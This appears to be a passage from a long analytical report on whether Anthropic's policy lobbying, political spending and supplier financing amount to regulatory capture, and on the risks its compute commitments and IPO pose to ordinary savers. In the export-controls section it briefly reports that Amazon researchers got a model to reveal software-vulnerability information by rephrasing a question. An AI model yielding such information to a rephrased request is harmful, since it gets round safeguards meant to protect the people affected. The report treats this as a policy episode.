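A law would be safer than a private pact. Antitrust law protects companies that jointly ask the government for a rule, even one that hurts their competitors. The plaintiffs say they don't object to the companies asking Congress or the White House to regulate AI, according to the Associated Press' *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). By November Amodei was proposing that Congress write the speed limit into law. Legislators could then decide in public which companies it covers and when it ends. The companies would still lobby over the details, but they wouldn't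 enforce the limit on each other.

### Applying the capture test

Anthropic's accusers rarely define the public interest, which is the first step of Carpenter and Moss's test. A simple definition could be that a safety law serves the public if it prevents more harm than it costs. If ten large developers each spend $20 million a year on SB 53, the law costs $200 million a year. If an AI catastrophe would do $100 billion in damage, the law would pay for itself by making one less likely by 0.2 percentage points a year. For someone who puts the yearly risk at 1%, that means removing a fifth of it, which is a lot to expect from published documents. A far smaller reduction would be enough for someone who fears a much larger catastrophe. A full account would also include any harm from weaker competition, but SB 53 exempts so many companies that this should be close to zero.

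Most of these rules don't meet the second step, a shift in policy away from that interest and toward the industry's, because the policy either never changed or moved against Anthropic. SB 1047 did not become law, the framework is a proposal, the administration scorned the antitrust waiver, and the White House exempted open-weight models from its tests. Export controls did change, but before Anthropic had much influence.

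The remaining laws, in California, New York and Illinois, moved policy toward what Anthropic wanted, and they suit a company that already did much of what they require. But their burden falls on the richest developers, and nobody has shown that they leave the public worse off. The Illinois law comes closest to meeting that second step because it requires audits, which cost more than documents and could become a formality. A critic who believes that AI poses no serious danger would say it already does.

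The third step requires action and intent, and the action is easy to establish. Amodei has said that he redesigned one bill and called a governor about it, and that his company was important in passing the Illinois law. He has some reason to exaggerate his influence to an audience that doubts his commitment, and Illinois legislators could copy two other states' laws. Even so, the actions he describes could plausibly change a law.

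Whether Anthropic intends the rules to hold back its rivals is harder to establish. The prospectus warning that Lansing quoted, about rules slowing Anthropic's growth, is weak evidence that it doesn't. No document has surfaced in which anyone at the company describes a law as a way to hold rivals back, but the lawsuit could produce one if the court lets the plaintiffs search the companies' internal messages.

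On this evidence, the state laws don't count as barriers to competition. The charge would be much stronger if Congress passed the framework with the $1 billion spending test and a power to delay releases, and the agency then delayed a new laboratory's model while Claude stayed on sale. It would also be stronger if the companies got a waiver to agree on pace among themselves, without any challenger taking part.

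## Anthropic's political spending and its conflicts with the government

Anthropic spent more on American politics in 2026 than in any earlier year, and it had a worse relationship with the federal government than any of its main competitors did. The spending is evidence that Anthropic tries to shape the rules, and the government's treatment of the company is some evidence of how successful it has been in Washington.

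### Federal lobbying

Companies must report every quarter what they spend on lobbying Congress and federal agencies. Anthropic spent $1.6 million in the first quarter of 2026, up from $360,000 a year earlier, according to Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026). By the end of June it had spent $3.53 million for the year, nearly three times as much as in the first half of 2025, according to Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, a Norwegian summary of reporting by the Financial Times.

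| Company | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | about $3 million | $3.5 million |
| OpenAI | about $3 million | $2.2 million |
| Microsoft | $10.1 million | about $5.3 million |
| Google | $16.6 million, including the rest of Alphabet | about $6.5 million |
| Meta | about $26 million | about $13.1 million |

The 2025 totals for Microsoft and for Alphabet, Google's parent company, come from the campaign group Issue One, whose report Raw Story covered. The other 2025 totals are rounded sums of the companies' quarterly reports. The figures for Alphabet and Google aren't comparable. For the first quarter of 2026, Tech Oversight reports $4.1 million for Alphabet and Axios reports $2.9 million for Google, presumably because other Alphabet businesses lobby too. The second-quarter figures in the totals for Microsoft and Meta come from Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending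 amid AI policy fights* (2026).

Meta spent almost four times as much as Anthropic in those six months. At its first-half pace, Anthropic would spend about $7 million in a year, less than it took in from customers every hour in August.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million on lobbying in the third quarter, 23% more than in the second, according to POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026). That implies about $6.1 million for the second quarter. But OpenAI and Anthropic together reported only $3.17 million for those months, and Nvidia spent less than Anthropic alone, according to Stan's *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (2026). POGO therefore seems to count some spending that the other totals leave out. Meta spent $5.9 million in the third quarter, still the most of any large technology company, according to Gold's *Meta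 tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026).

These totals probably understate Anthropic's influence. They leave out lobbying in the states, where the company has had its successes. Some of the most effective lobbying is also cheap. Amodei's telephone call to Governor Newsom cost almost nothing, and circulating a draft bill in Congress costs a few salaries. The totals also don't show what a company lobbied for. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the nonprofit Alliance for Secure AI Action, told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". Anthropic is an obvious exception, more so in elections than in lobbying.

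### Two rival networks of super PACs

A super PAC is a US political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it doesn't coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future, a network of super PACs launched in August 2025, supports light regulation and a single set of national AI rules that overrides state laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave another $25 million, according to *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026).

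The rival network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards. Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First Action, the nonprofit at the network's centre, according to *The AI Factions*, a guide from the Higher Ground Institute (Gage, 2026). Earle (2026) reported in *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress* that half of the money arrived in late July. Earle calls Public First Action a super PAC, but it is a nonprofit, and nonprofits of this kind, unlike super PACs, usually don't have to name their donors. Each network has one arm that supports Democrats and another that supports Republicans.

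Leading the Future received at least $75 million from four people, almost twice what Anthropic gave. But super PACs that, like Leading the Future, favour light regulation had spent less on candidates by 6 November ($27.9 million) than those favouring safeguards ($44.4 million), according to figures from the publication Transformer that Gage cites. The $44.4 million includes spending by groups with other backers, such as teachers' unions, so it doesn't measure Anthropic's money.

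Part of the explanation is that AI money became embarrassing. *AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026) reports that Brockman withdrew a planned second gift of $25 million, partly because OpenAI's staff revolted. Leading the Future finished the election with just over $20 million unspent.

In *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026), the Campaign Legal Center, which wants stricter limits on political money, counted more than $180 million in gifts from AI developers, executives and investors to super PACs and nonprofits before the midterms. Anthropic gave $40 million, less than a quarter of the total, but that was still a large sum for one company, nearly six times what it spends on lobbying in a year.

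### How the candidates did

The two networks fought hardest over Alex Bores, a New York legislator who co-wrote the state's RAISE Act and ran for Congress in June's Democratic primary in Manhattan. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million to help him, Sataua reported. Earle gives a lower figure, $10 million, for all the groups linked to Anthropic. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety.

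In November, Democrats won control of Congress, according to Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*. These are the main results for the two networks, leaving out the safe seats where Leading the Future spent most of its general-election money:

| Network | Democrats it backed | Republicans it backed |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Jared Moskowitz (Florida) won | Darline Graham (South Carolina), Aaron Flint (Montana) and Laurie Buckhout (North Carolina) lost |
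| Public First | Manny Rutinel (Colorado), Brian Poindexter (Ohio), Bob Brooks (Pennsylvania) and Scott Wiener (California) won | Pete Ricketts (Nebraska) won. Carlos De La Cruz and Alex Mealer (Texas), Rhett Marques (Alabama) and Scott Singer (Florida) lost |

All five Democrats in the table won, and seven of the eight Republicans lost. A candidate's party predicted the result much better than which network paid for the advertisements. Democrats took more than 40 House seats from Republicans that night, so any group that had backed Republicans in close races was likely to see many of them lose. By late October, groups that promote AI had spent $18.5 million supporting Republicans and $11 million supporting Democrats, according to *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms* (Rouhandeh, 2026).

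According to Gage, Leading the Future's only win outside the safe seats was Moskowitz's in Florida's 25th district, where the networks backed opposing candidates. Public First's Republican arm spent about $857,000 on Singer, more than three times what Leading the Future spent on Moskowitz, and Singer lost by five points.

In one race, the money may have hurt the candidate it supported. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that two super PACs linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million supporting Graham for the Senate, and that her opponent called her "Data Center Darline". Voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures the same day.

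It is hard to say how much AI affected the congressional elections. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) write for the Center for AI Safety, which would have preferred a clearer result. Their article, *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation*, cites a poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote, but more cited other issues, such as corruption and the cost of living.

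Wiener matters most for Anthropic's influence. He wrote both SB 1047 and SB 53 as a state senator, and he will now be able to write federal bills. Public First had little effect on which party won his seat, since San Francisco was certain to elect a Democrat. He is also a poor example of a bought ally, because Anthropic tried for much of 2024 to soften SB 1047.

### Who pays for the campaign for a regulator

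In September, David Strom, a columnist for the conservative site HotAir, argued in *The 'AI Regulator' The Companies Are Agitating for Is...the AI Companies* (Strom, 2026) that the AI companies were paying for the campaign to regulate them. He described a familiar method of stoking fear, taking control of the story and then handing power and money to the "right" people. He conceded that the warnings contained "a kernel of truth", but proposed making AI companies liable for the harm they cause, which he thought would restrain them better than regulations.

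His headline is almost literally true of the FINRA-style regulator that Amodei endorsed in August, because AI companies would presumably fund it.

Whether companies also pay the campaigners depends on whose money counts as a company's:

| Source of money | Examples |
|---|---|
| An AI company | Anthropic's $40 million to Public First Action |
| Executives and staff of AI companies | Amodei and Anthropic researchers, who gave to Public First's super PACs; staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, who helped fund Dream NYC; AI workers who gave to Guardrails Alliance |
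| Other donors | Chris Larsen, co-founder of the cryptocurrency company Ripple; the investor Jacob Eliosoff; teachers' unions; the philanthropy Coefficient Giving |

Strom's charge is right about Public First. Anthropic's gift is far larger than any other publicly known gift on that side, and a network that depends so heavily on one company can't be disinterested about how that company is regulated.

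The charge is less accurate for the movement as a whole. Curi reported that AI safety groups and individual donors had spent $48 million on races by mid-October. Anthropic's share is unclear, because a nonprofit may not spend the gifts it receives on candidates, and Earle found in September that Public First Action still had most of its money. Guardrails Alliance had raised $11.7 million, partly from tech workers and unions. Eliosoff said he started giving because he feared that Leading the Future would frighten politicians into silence, as he thought the cryptocurrency industry had done in 2024.

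Employees' donations are harder to classify. An OpenAI researcher who donates in support of strict rules is probably acting against his financial interest, and certainly against the politics of the company's president. An Anthropic researcher who does the same agrees with his employer and may own millions of dollars of its shares, so his gift is only partly independent, even if he would have made it anyway. Coefficient Giving is also only partly independent. Curi says it has close ties to AI executives, especially at Anthropic, and its main funder, the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, was an early investor in Anthropic.

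Earle also counts the more than $20 million that Reed Hastings, a member of Anthropic's board, and his wife gave to Democrats in recent years. These donations are weak evidence about AI policy, because Hastings co-founded Netflix and rich people give to parties for many reasons.

Strom's phrase "the AI companies" is also misleading, because AI money paid for both sides. If the whole industry wanted a regulator for its own protection, Brockman and Andreessen would have had no reason to spend tens of millions of dollars opposing the candidates who promised one. Critics could still make the narrower charge that Anthropic wants rules that would help it more than OpenAI. The amounts spent can't settle that, because Anthropic would need to spend money whether it was campaigning honestly for good rules or cynically for rules that favored it.

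### The Pentagon's designation

The Pentagon was a customer of Anthropic, which wanted assurances that the armed forces would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions, and in March 2026 it designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers whose products could endanger military systems. *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that by June the Pentagon had moved at least two-thirds of its AI work to other companies' models. Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, boasted that it had kicked Anthropic out of the building "forever".

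The government had made two designations under different laws, and the courts ruled differently on them. In August a federal court in California ruled that one was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk, the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explained in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The September ruling still stood in mid-November.

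The rulings are compatible, because a government can have lawful grounds for one decision and an unlawful motive for another. But the appeals court's reasoning would apply equally to OpenAI and Google if a department used their models, because every developer can change how its models behave. The government singled out the company that had argued with it, which makes the California court's finding of retaliation easier to believe.

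This dispute is weaker evidence about regulatory capture than it first appears, because the Pentagon was buying AI, not regulating it, and the two sides disagreed over the terms of use. A company could lose a quarrel with a customer and still have great influence over the officials who write safety rules. The Commerce Department's action in June is more relevant to the charge, because Anthropic's leaked bill would have relied on that department to go to court over dangerous models.

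### The June export controls

On 12 June, two days after Amodei published his essay asking for a legal power to block dangerous AI, the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The department used export controls, which normally restrict sales of sensitive technology abroad. Anthropic took both models offline for everyone, probably because it couldn't reliably check users' nationalities.

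Media reports traced the order to Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors. Amazon's researchers had reportedly found that they could get Fable to reveal information about software vulnerabilities by rephrasing a question, and Amazon took this finding to the White House. Anthropic called the vulnerabilities minor and said OpenAI's GPT-5.5 would provide the same information without any rephrasing. Dozens of security executives signed a letter calling this ability a normal feature of any model that can write secure code. One of them, Chris Wysopal of the security company Veracode, told Roytburg that there was "nothing open and public" about how the government was deciding.

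Amazon also sells competing models, and one analyst told Roytburg that Amazon would often see Anthropic as the enemy. If rivalry was the motive, Amazon raised a competitor's costs with the government's help, and Anthropic was the victim. But Anthropic had accounted for more than half of Amazon's record profit in the previous quarter, so Amazon would have been damaging its own investment. Amazon may simply have been alarmed by what its researchers found, and some reports suggested it had warned Anthropic first.

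The models returned on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). At May's pace of $47 billion a year, Anthropic's sales over those 19 days would have been about $2.4 billion. Losing only 1% of that to the order would have cost Anthropic $24 million, more than three times its annual federal lobbying spending.

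The government's new caution also affected OpenAI. Lawfare reported that the company limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. That request came before the model was released, whereas Anthropic received an order after customers had begun using its models. Amodei had been asking the government to base blocking decisions on published tests, but it issued this order after a private tip.

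### The warning in the prospectus

Anthropic told investors in October that it could be "disproportionately or selectively targeted" because of its positions on AI safety. Axios reported the phrase, and Political Wire's *Anthropic Warns of Trump Backlash in IPO Filing* (2026) repeated it. According to Stanciuc, the company said officials might investigate it, apply rules to it selectively, or treat it worse in government contracts and staff visa decisions. It also listed a Federal Trade Commission inquiry, the possible return of the export controls, and antitrust scrutiny of its deals with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Broadcom.

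This warning is stronger evidence than most prospectus warnings because some of what it describes had already happened. President Trump had called Anthropic an "out-of-control, Radical Left AI company" and, in September, mocked Amodei as a "perfect little angel".

Anthropic still had some access to the White House. Lansing noted that Amodei attended Trump's meeting of AI executives that same month and had a private dinner with him, where they reportedly discussed regulation. Anthropic told investors that it expected to keep making political contributions and arguing for regulation. It also complained that regulators had used its safety disclosures as grounds for examining it more closely than less open competitors.

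### What the losses say about capture

A company that had captured its federal regulators would not expect them to take its best products off the market. The events of 2026, together with the refusal of an antitrust waiver and the exemption of open-weight models from government tests, make it very hard to argue, as some critics do, that Anthropic controlled federal AI policy under Trump.

Critics could reply that the losses came from the White House and the departments under it, and that Anthropic's influence lies elsewhere. That is a fair point about the states. While Commerce was keeping Anthropic's models off the market in June, the Illinois audit bill that the company had lobbied for was awaiting the governor's signature. The governor signed it on 6 July despite a hostile president.

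The spending's effect on Congress is harder to judge, because most of Anthropic's election money was meant to influence a Congress that hasn't met yet. From January it will have a Democratic majority and several members whom Public First supported. But Leading the Future pointed out to Curi that an AI law would need 60 votes in the Senate, and therefore Republican support, and Public First's attempt to elect sympathetic Republicans mostly failed. Trump could also veto whatever passed. Anthropic's spending may have made Republican votes harder to win, since Trump's allies now treat the company and the safety movement as political opponents.

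The losses also don't show that Anthropic never attempted capture, since attempts can fail and $40 million is a serious effort. But a company that sincerely wanted strict rules for everyone, itself included, would have spent the money in much the same way. Public First's support for people who wrote laws that Anthropic had once tried to soften fits this explanation slightly better than it fits attempted capture.

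If the new Congress passed a law like Anthropic's leaked bill with the votes of members Public First had helped elect, the $40 million would be much stronger evidence of capture than it is today. That would be true even though the government's conduct in June would have given Anthropic a respectable reason to ask for such a law.

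## Circular financing and the risk to ordinary savers

Anthropic can have power over people whose savings depend on it, even if it keeps losing in Washington. It has promised its suppliers about $900 billion. Some of those suppliers own large parts of the company, and funds that hold Americans' retirement savings have started to buy its shares. Critics on the left are especially worried about circular financing, in which a supplier invests in a customer that then spends the money on the supplier's products.

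### How circular financing works

Suppose a cloud company, which rents out computing power, pays $10 billion for a tenth of an AI company. In return, the AI company signs a purchase commitment, a contract to buy computing power in future years. It promises to spend $10 billion a year for four years. In the first year it sells $5 billion of AI services to its own customers. At the end of that year, other investors buy shares in the AI company at twice the original price. Ignoring all other costs, the two companies' accounts would look like this:

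| Event | Cloud company | AI company |
|---|---|---|
| The investment | Exchanges $10 billion in cash for shares worth $10 billion, with no expense | Gains $10 billion in cash, with no revenue |
| The first year's computing | $10 billion in revenue | $10 billion in expenses |
| Sales to the AI company's customers | Nothing | $5 billion in revenue |
| The share price doubles | $10 billion gain on its shares | Nothing |

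The AI company paid for its computing with $5 billion from customers and $5 billion from the cloud company's investment, so half of the cloud company's new revenue was its own money. The accounts are accurate, because the cloud company did supply the computing, but an investor who looked only at its revenue might think demand for AI was twice as strong as it was. The gain on the shares also makes the cloud company look richer, although it has received no cash for them.

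If the AI company's customers spend $10 billion in the second year and more after that, their spending covers the whole bill, and the early investment proves sensible. But if they keep spending $5 billion a year, the AI company uses up the rest of the investment in the second year. In the third it owes $10 billion and has only $5 billion coming in. The cloud company's sales to the AI company fall by half, its shares in the AI company lose most of their value, and it is left with half-empty data centres that it may have borrowed money to build. Investors might not have expected this, because companies usually disclose future purchases in the notes to their accounts and don't record them as debts.

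Ordinary supplier credit also helps a customer buy the supplier's product. For example, a tractor maker might let a farmer pay over three years. The farmer owes the money even if the harvest fails, and the tractor maker lists the unpaid amount in its accounts, where investors can compare it with sales. The tractor maker can lose roughly the price of the tractor at most, and it doesn't book a profit when the farm's valuation rises. A supplier that takes shares in its customer instead has no right to repayment. This is easier on a struggling customer, but the supplier can lose its investment and its future sales at the same time.

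### Anthropic's suppliers and investors

Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell computing power to Anthropic, own shares in it and buy its models. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) takes the terms of these deals from the October prospectus. A week later, Anthropic raised its minimum spending with Google, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026). The figures for Microsoft's and Nvidia's investments come from *Anthropic IPO Preview* and date from November 2025.

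| Company | Recent investment | Further money on offer | Minimum Anthropic must spend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $5 billion | Up to $15 billion, in steps as Anthropic meets targets for computing capacity | $110.0 billion by April 2036 |
| Google | $10 billion | Up to $20 billion by December 2030, with conditions that include revenue targets | $121.3 billion by July 2033 |
| Microsoft | Up to $5 billion | | $44.9 billion by May 2033 |
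| Nvidia | Up to $10 billion | | No figure, though it makes the chips in some of the computing power Anthropic rents |

If the three cloud companies paid everything in the table, the total would be $55 billion, about a fifth of the $276.2 billion that Anthropic must spend with them. The share in the invented example was a quarter, so the comparison is fair, and counting earlier investments by Amazon and Google would bring the real share closer to that. The other four fifths of Anthropic's spending has to come from customers or other investors. Circular financing therefore helps explain how Anthropic could sign such large contracts, but it explains less about how Anthropic will pay for them.

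The conditions on Google's funding may matter more than the amount. Google can defer the part tied to revenue targets if Anthropic misses them. Anthropic says it has exceeded the targets in the past. But if its customers cut back, it would lose sales and might lose access to Google's money just when it needed the cash, while still owing Google the minimum payments.

Broadcom's arrangement is closer to ordinary supplier credit. According to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026), Broadcom leases chips to Anthropic and has agreed to finance the rent through notes worth up to $42 billion. The notes carry 9% interest, which Anthropic can add to the debt instead of paying in cash. If Anthropic borrowed $10 billion this way and paid nothing for five years, it would owe about $15.4 billion.

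Amazon has more to lose as an investor in Anthropic than as a supplier. At the end of September, it valued its holdings in Anthropic at $238.7 billion, more than twice Anthropic's minimum spending with it, according to *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). Most of that value is in notes, which are loans that can turn into shares. A 12% limit on Amazon's ownership, which Amazon can waive, stopped it from converting all of them. Amazon valued the notes at $146.2 billion, while Anthropic valued them at $130.5 billion on the same day. Some difference is normal because the two companies are on opposite sides of the loan, but $15.7 billion is a large difference.

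An ordinary investor would struggle to put these connections together. Cape Fear Advisors compared Anthropic's prospectus with its partners' 2026 filings and found 18 financial or commercial relationships, of which both sides named only four. Alphabet, Google's parent, refers to its customer only as "a private company". One reason is that Anthropic isn't a very large customer for the biggest suppliers. Its yearly commitment equals about 4% of Alphabet's revenue, 2% of Microsoft's and 1.5% of Amazon's, compared with 39% for Akamai and Broadcom and 63% for SpaceX. The commitment to Nscale, a young data centre company, is about 23 times Nscale's revenue. If Anthropic failed to pay, the smaller suppliers would be in far more danger than the biggest ones.

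Anthropic says the deals help it get computing power quickly enough. In a funding announcement published by GIC, the Singaporean state fund that invested in it, Anthropic said these relationships would help it expand "at the pace our customers need". That is probably true, since few other companies could supply so much. The critics could also be right, because a supplier with a useful product can still have a financial reason to make demand for it look strong.

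### The $900 billion in commitments

The prospectus gave outsiders their first detailed look at Anthropic's finances. The quarterly figures for 2026 have not yet been audited and come from Rijo (2026), *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. The first-quarter figures are his half-year totals minus his second-quarter totals.

| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Operating profit or loss |
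|---|---|---|
| First | $4.7 billion | $1.7 billion loss |
| Second | $11.6 billion | $1.0 billion profit |
| Third | $17.0 billion | $0.6 billion loss |

Anthropic blamed the third-quarter loss mainly on a $2 billion charge for matching its employees' donations and on spending $5 billion on computing power at short notice, which costs much more than booking it years ahead. Without the donation charge, it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion.

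Anthropic's net loss looks far worse, at $80.7 billion for the first half of the year. Most of it comes from Amazon's notes. They become more valuable as Anthropic does, and because Anthropic owes them, accounting rules require it to record the increase as a loss. By the end of September it had recorded $94.3 billion of these losses, none of which it paid in cash. Critics are therefore mistaken to cite the net loss as evidence that Anthropic is burning through money.

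Anthropic's compute commitments are a better reason to worry. The company put them at $895.4 billion on 2 November and at $900.9 billion eight days later, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Of the larger total, $70.7 billion is due in the 12 months after September 2026 and $451.6 billion before the end of 2030. Nearly all the rest is due between 2031 and 2045.

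Anthropic can afford the first year of its commitments. It had $96 billion in cash before the listing, according to Scherer, and the share sales in November brought the total to roughly $200 billion, before fees and the autumn's spending. The following years are harder, because the commitments average about $117 billion a year between October 2027 and the end of 2030, while Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $68 billion at an annual rate. Computing costs were 55% of revenue in the first half of 2026, Zinner reported. To keep that ratio, Anthropic would need revenue of about $213 billion a year, roughly three times its current pace. The offer price also seemed to require annual revenue of about $200 billion, so savers who own the shares and suppliers who signed the contracts are relying on much the same growth.

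The total overstates what Anthropic must pay in some respects. It seems to include up to $120.5 billion for SpaceXAI, and either company can end those agreements with 90 days' notice once their initial periods expire in January and March 2027. Anthropic also starts paying the cloud companies only as they deliver computing power, so delays to data centres would delay its payments. But its October table excludes another $125 billion to $150 billion that it expects to pay for capacity using Google's chips, because the amount depends on how much capacity arrives and on what terms.

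Scherer counts at least $582 billion in commitments that Anthropic can't cancel, owed to Amazon, AMD, Broadcom, Google and Microsoft. The agreements with the three cloud companies don't let Anthropic pay less if demand is weak, and it can leave only if the supplier seriously breaches the contract and doesn't fix the breach. Scherer calls these obligations "effectively debts". The comparison is a little unfair while Anthropic wants the computing power, because a borrower has already received the money it owes, whereas Anthropic will receive computing power for each payment. The comparison becomes fair if demand falls, since Anthropic would then be paying for machines it doesn't use.

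Anthropic's customers have made no comparable commitment. Most of its revenue comes from businesses that pay for what they use and can cut back or leave with little or no notice, according to *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026). In June 2026 Anthropic had about $10.8 billion of contracted sales still to deliver, equal to about 15% of its own commitments due in the first year. It has been offering discounts to customers who sign long contracts with minimum payments, which would reduce the mismatch.

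Amodei acknowledged the danger at a conference in December 2025, saying that buying too little computing power would send customers to competitors and buying too much could leave Anthropic unable to pay. He therefore plans around a growth scenario near the 10th percentile, which is more cautious than critics usually admit. If the estimate is right, there is still about a one-in-ten chance that growth will be worse, and nobody has much experience forecasting a company that grew this fast.

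### Sales through partners

Amazon, Google and Microsoft also sell Claude through their own cloud services, and Anthropic counts the full value of those sales as revenue, as Axios reported in October in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*. If a business pays Amazon $100 to use Claude and Amazon keeps $20, Anthropic records $100 in revenue and $20 in costs. A company that counted only its own share would record $80 in revenue and the same profit.

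The correct method depends mostly on which company is really selling the service to the customer, so counting in full can be proper. But counting in full makes Anthropic look larger beside a competitor that uses the other method, and makes its shares look cheaper relative to sales. The difference can be large. According to Axios' sources, a widely reported figure of $70 billion for OpenAI's annual revenue included about $20 billion added to count partners' sales as Anthropic does.

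This practice is separate from circular financing because the $100 in the example comes from a real customer. The two overlap when a supplier buys Claude for its own staff or products. Some of the money that Anthropic pays Amazon, Google and Microsoft then returns to Anthropic as revenue. To judge demand from other customers, investors would need to know how much.

### How the shares reach retirement accounts

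People who bought shares directly, including through the part of the offering that Anthropic set aside for individuals, chose to take the risk. Many other people will own Anthropic shares without having decided to. Most American workers who save for retirement through an employer use a 401(k), which lets them choose from a short list of funds. Many of these are index funds, which buy every company on a published list in proportion to the value of its publicly tradable shares. Their managers can't leave Anthropic out because they think it is too expensive.

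The index companies' rules decide when these funds buy, as Vanguard's *Anthropic’s IPO puts index rules in the spotlight* (2026) explains:

| Index | When it can add a very large new company |
|---|---|
| Morningstar, FTSE and Russell indexes | After 5 trading days |
| MSCI | After 10 trading days |
| Nasdaq-100 | After 15 trading days, if the company ranks in the top 40 |
| S&P 500 | After at least 12 months, and only if the company is profitable |

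Funds that follow the fastest indexes should therefore have bought Anthropic by the end of November. According to *AI: Feeding the Geese Again* (Parekh, 2026), the Nasdaq-100 will add it on 21 December, and JPMorgan expects funds that track the index to buy more than $12 billion of its shares. That is about an eighth of what the shares in the public offering were worth at the first day's close. Parekh compares the funds to geese force-fed for foie gras.

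His complaint is partly about a Nasdaq rule change that created the faster route in time for SpaceX's listing in June. Tiarsmith (2026), in *Millions of 401(k) Holders Could Be Forced to Buy Anthropic Stock*, estimated that forced buying of SpaceX cost retirement accounts $500 million. That is about $7 for each of the roughly 70 million Americans with an active 401(k). Nasdaq competes with other exchanges for large listings, so it had a commercial reason to make the rule attractive to companies like Anthropic.

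The S&P 500 still protects savers by excluding Anthropic for a year, and possibly longer. The index's profitability test uses net income, so if Amazon still holds its Anthropic notes in late 2027, a rising share price could give Anthropic a paper loss and keep it out.

### What a fall would cost a saver

*Your Index Funds Will Soon Be Forced to Buy This $1.4 Trillion* (Liverance, 2026) used the example of a 67-year-old with $1.2 million spread across three index funds. Vanguard estimated that Anthropic would initially make up between 0.05% and 0.15% of its fund for the whole US stock market, because the public can trade so few of Anthropic's shares. A worker with $100,000 in that fund would therefore initially own at most $150 of Anthropic.

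That amount will grow as founders, employees and early investors sell. If every share eventually counted, a company worth $1.75 trillion would make up about 2.5% of the fund, or $2,500 of the worker's savings.

But the worker already had a lot of money invested in AI before Anthropic listed. Scherer said on a May call, published as The Capitol Forum's *Transcript of Conference Call* (2026), that the top eight companies in the S&P 500 were all technology companies deeply invested in AI and made up between a third and 40% of the index. The last two rows of this table assume that such companies make up 35% of the worker's fund.

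| What happens | Loss on $100,000 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic falls by 60% soon after listing | $90 |
| Anthropic falls by 60% after all its shares count | $1,500 |
| The large AI-linked companies fall by half | $17,500 |
| They fall by half and everything else falls by 10% | $24,000 |

Anthropic's collapse would therefore barely hurt this worker unless it brought down other companies. It might, because Amazon and Google have recorded large gains on their shares in Anthropic, and because investors would doubt other AI companies if a leading one couldn't pay its bills. A fall in share prices would hurt a 67-year-old who sells shares to pay for groceries more than a 35-year-old who can wait for prices to recover.

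CPA Practice Advisor's *AI Giants May Soon Enter Your Retirement Portfolio. Should You Worry?* describes the same concentration as a possible benefit, since ordinary people could own part of something "foundational for the future". This is a good argument for index funds, which would have missed most of the gains from earlier technology companies if they could have bought only cautious ones, but it is less reassuring to someone whose fund already has a third of its money in AI companies.

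### The Roosevelt Institute, Ramzanali and Scherer on an AI crash

In December, the Roosevelt Institute asked Scherer, Advait Arun of the Center for Public Enterprise and Brian Chen of the research group Data & Society about AI's circular financing and what a downturn would do to Americans in general. It introduced their discussion by warning that "you don't have to own AI stocks to bear the risks". A construction worker with no savings could lose a job if companies stopped building data centres. Scherer had said in the May call that wealthy people own most shares, but the economy has come to depend on their spending, so a crash that made them cut back would also hurt people who work in shops and restaurants.

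Asad Ramzanali, who had been on the Institute's first panel, had already set out proposals for Congress in *After the AI Crash* (2026). It distinguishes between a bubble that bursts within the technology industry and a crash that spreads through the economy. The distinction is useful because Amazon or Google could survive the loss of an investment, while a small data centre company that had borrowed heavily might not be able to repay its lenders. His first group of proposals would stop two kinds of risky financial engineering, circular equity financing and large, opaque debts.

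Scherer's argument that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) should stop Anthropic's listing has three main parts:

1. Anthropic's commitments are so large that it needs extraordinary growth for years to pay them.
2. It probably won't achieve that growth, because many businesses see little return from AI, competitors sell similar models, and high costs leave little room for price cuts.
3. A public listing would therefore pass the eventual losses to workers and retirees.

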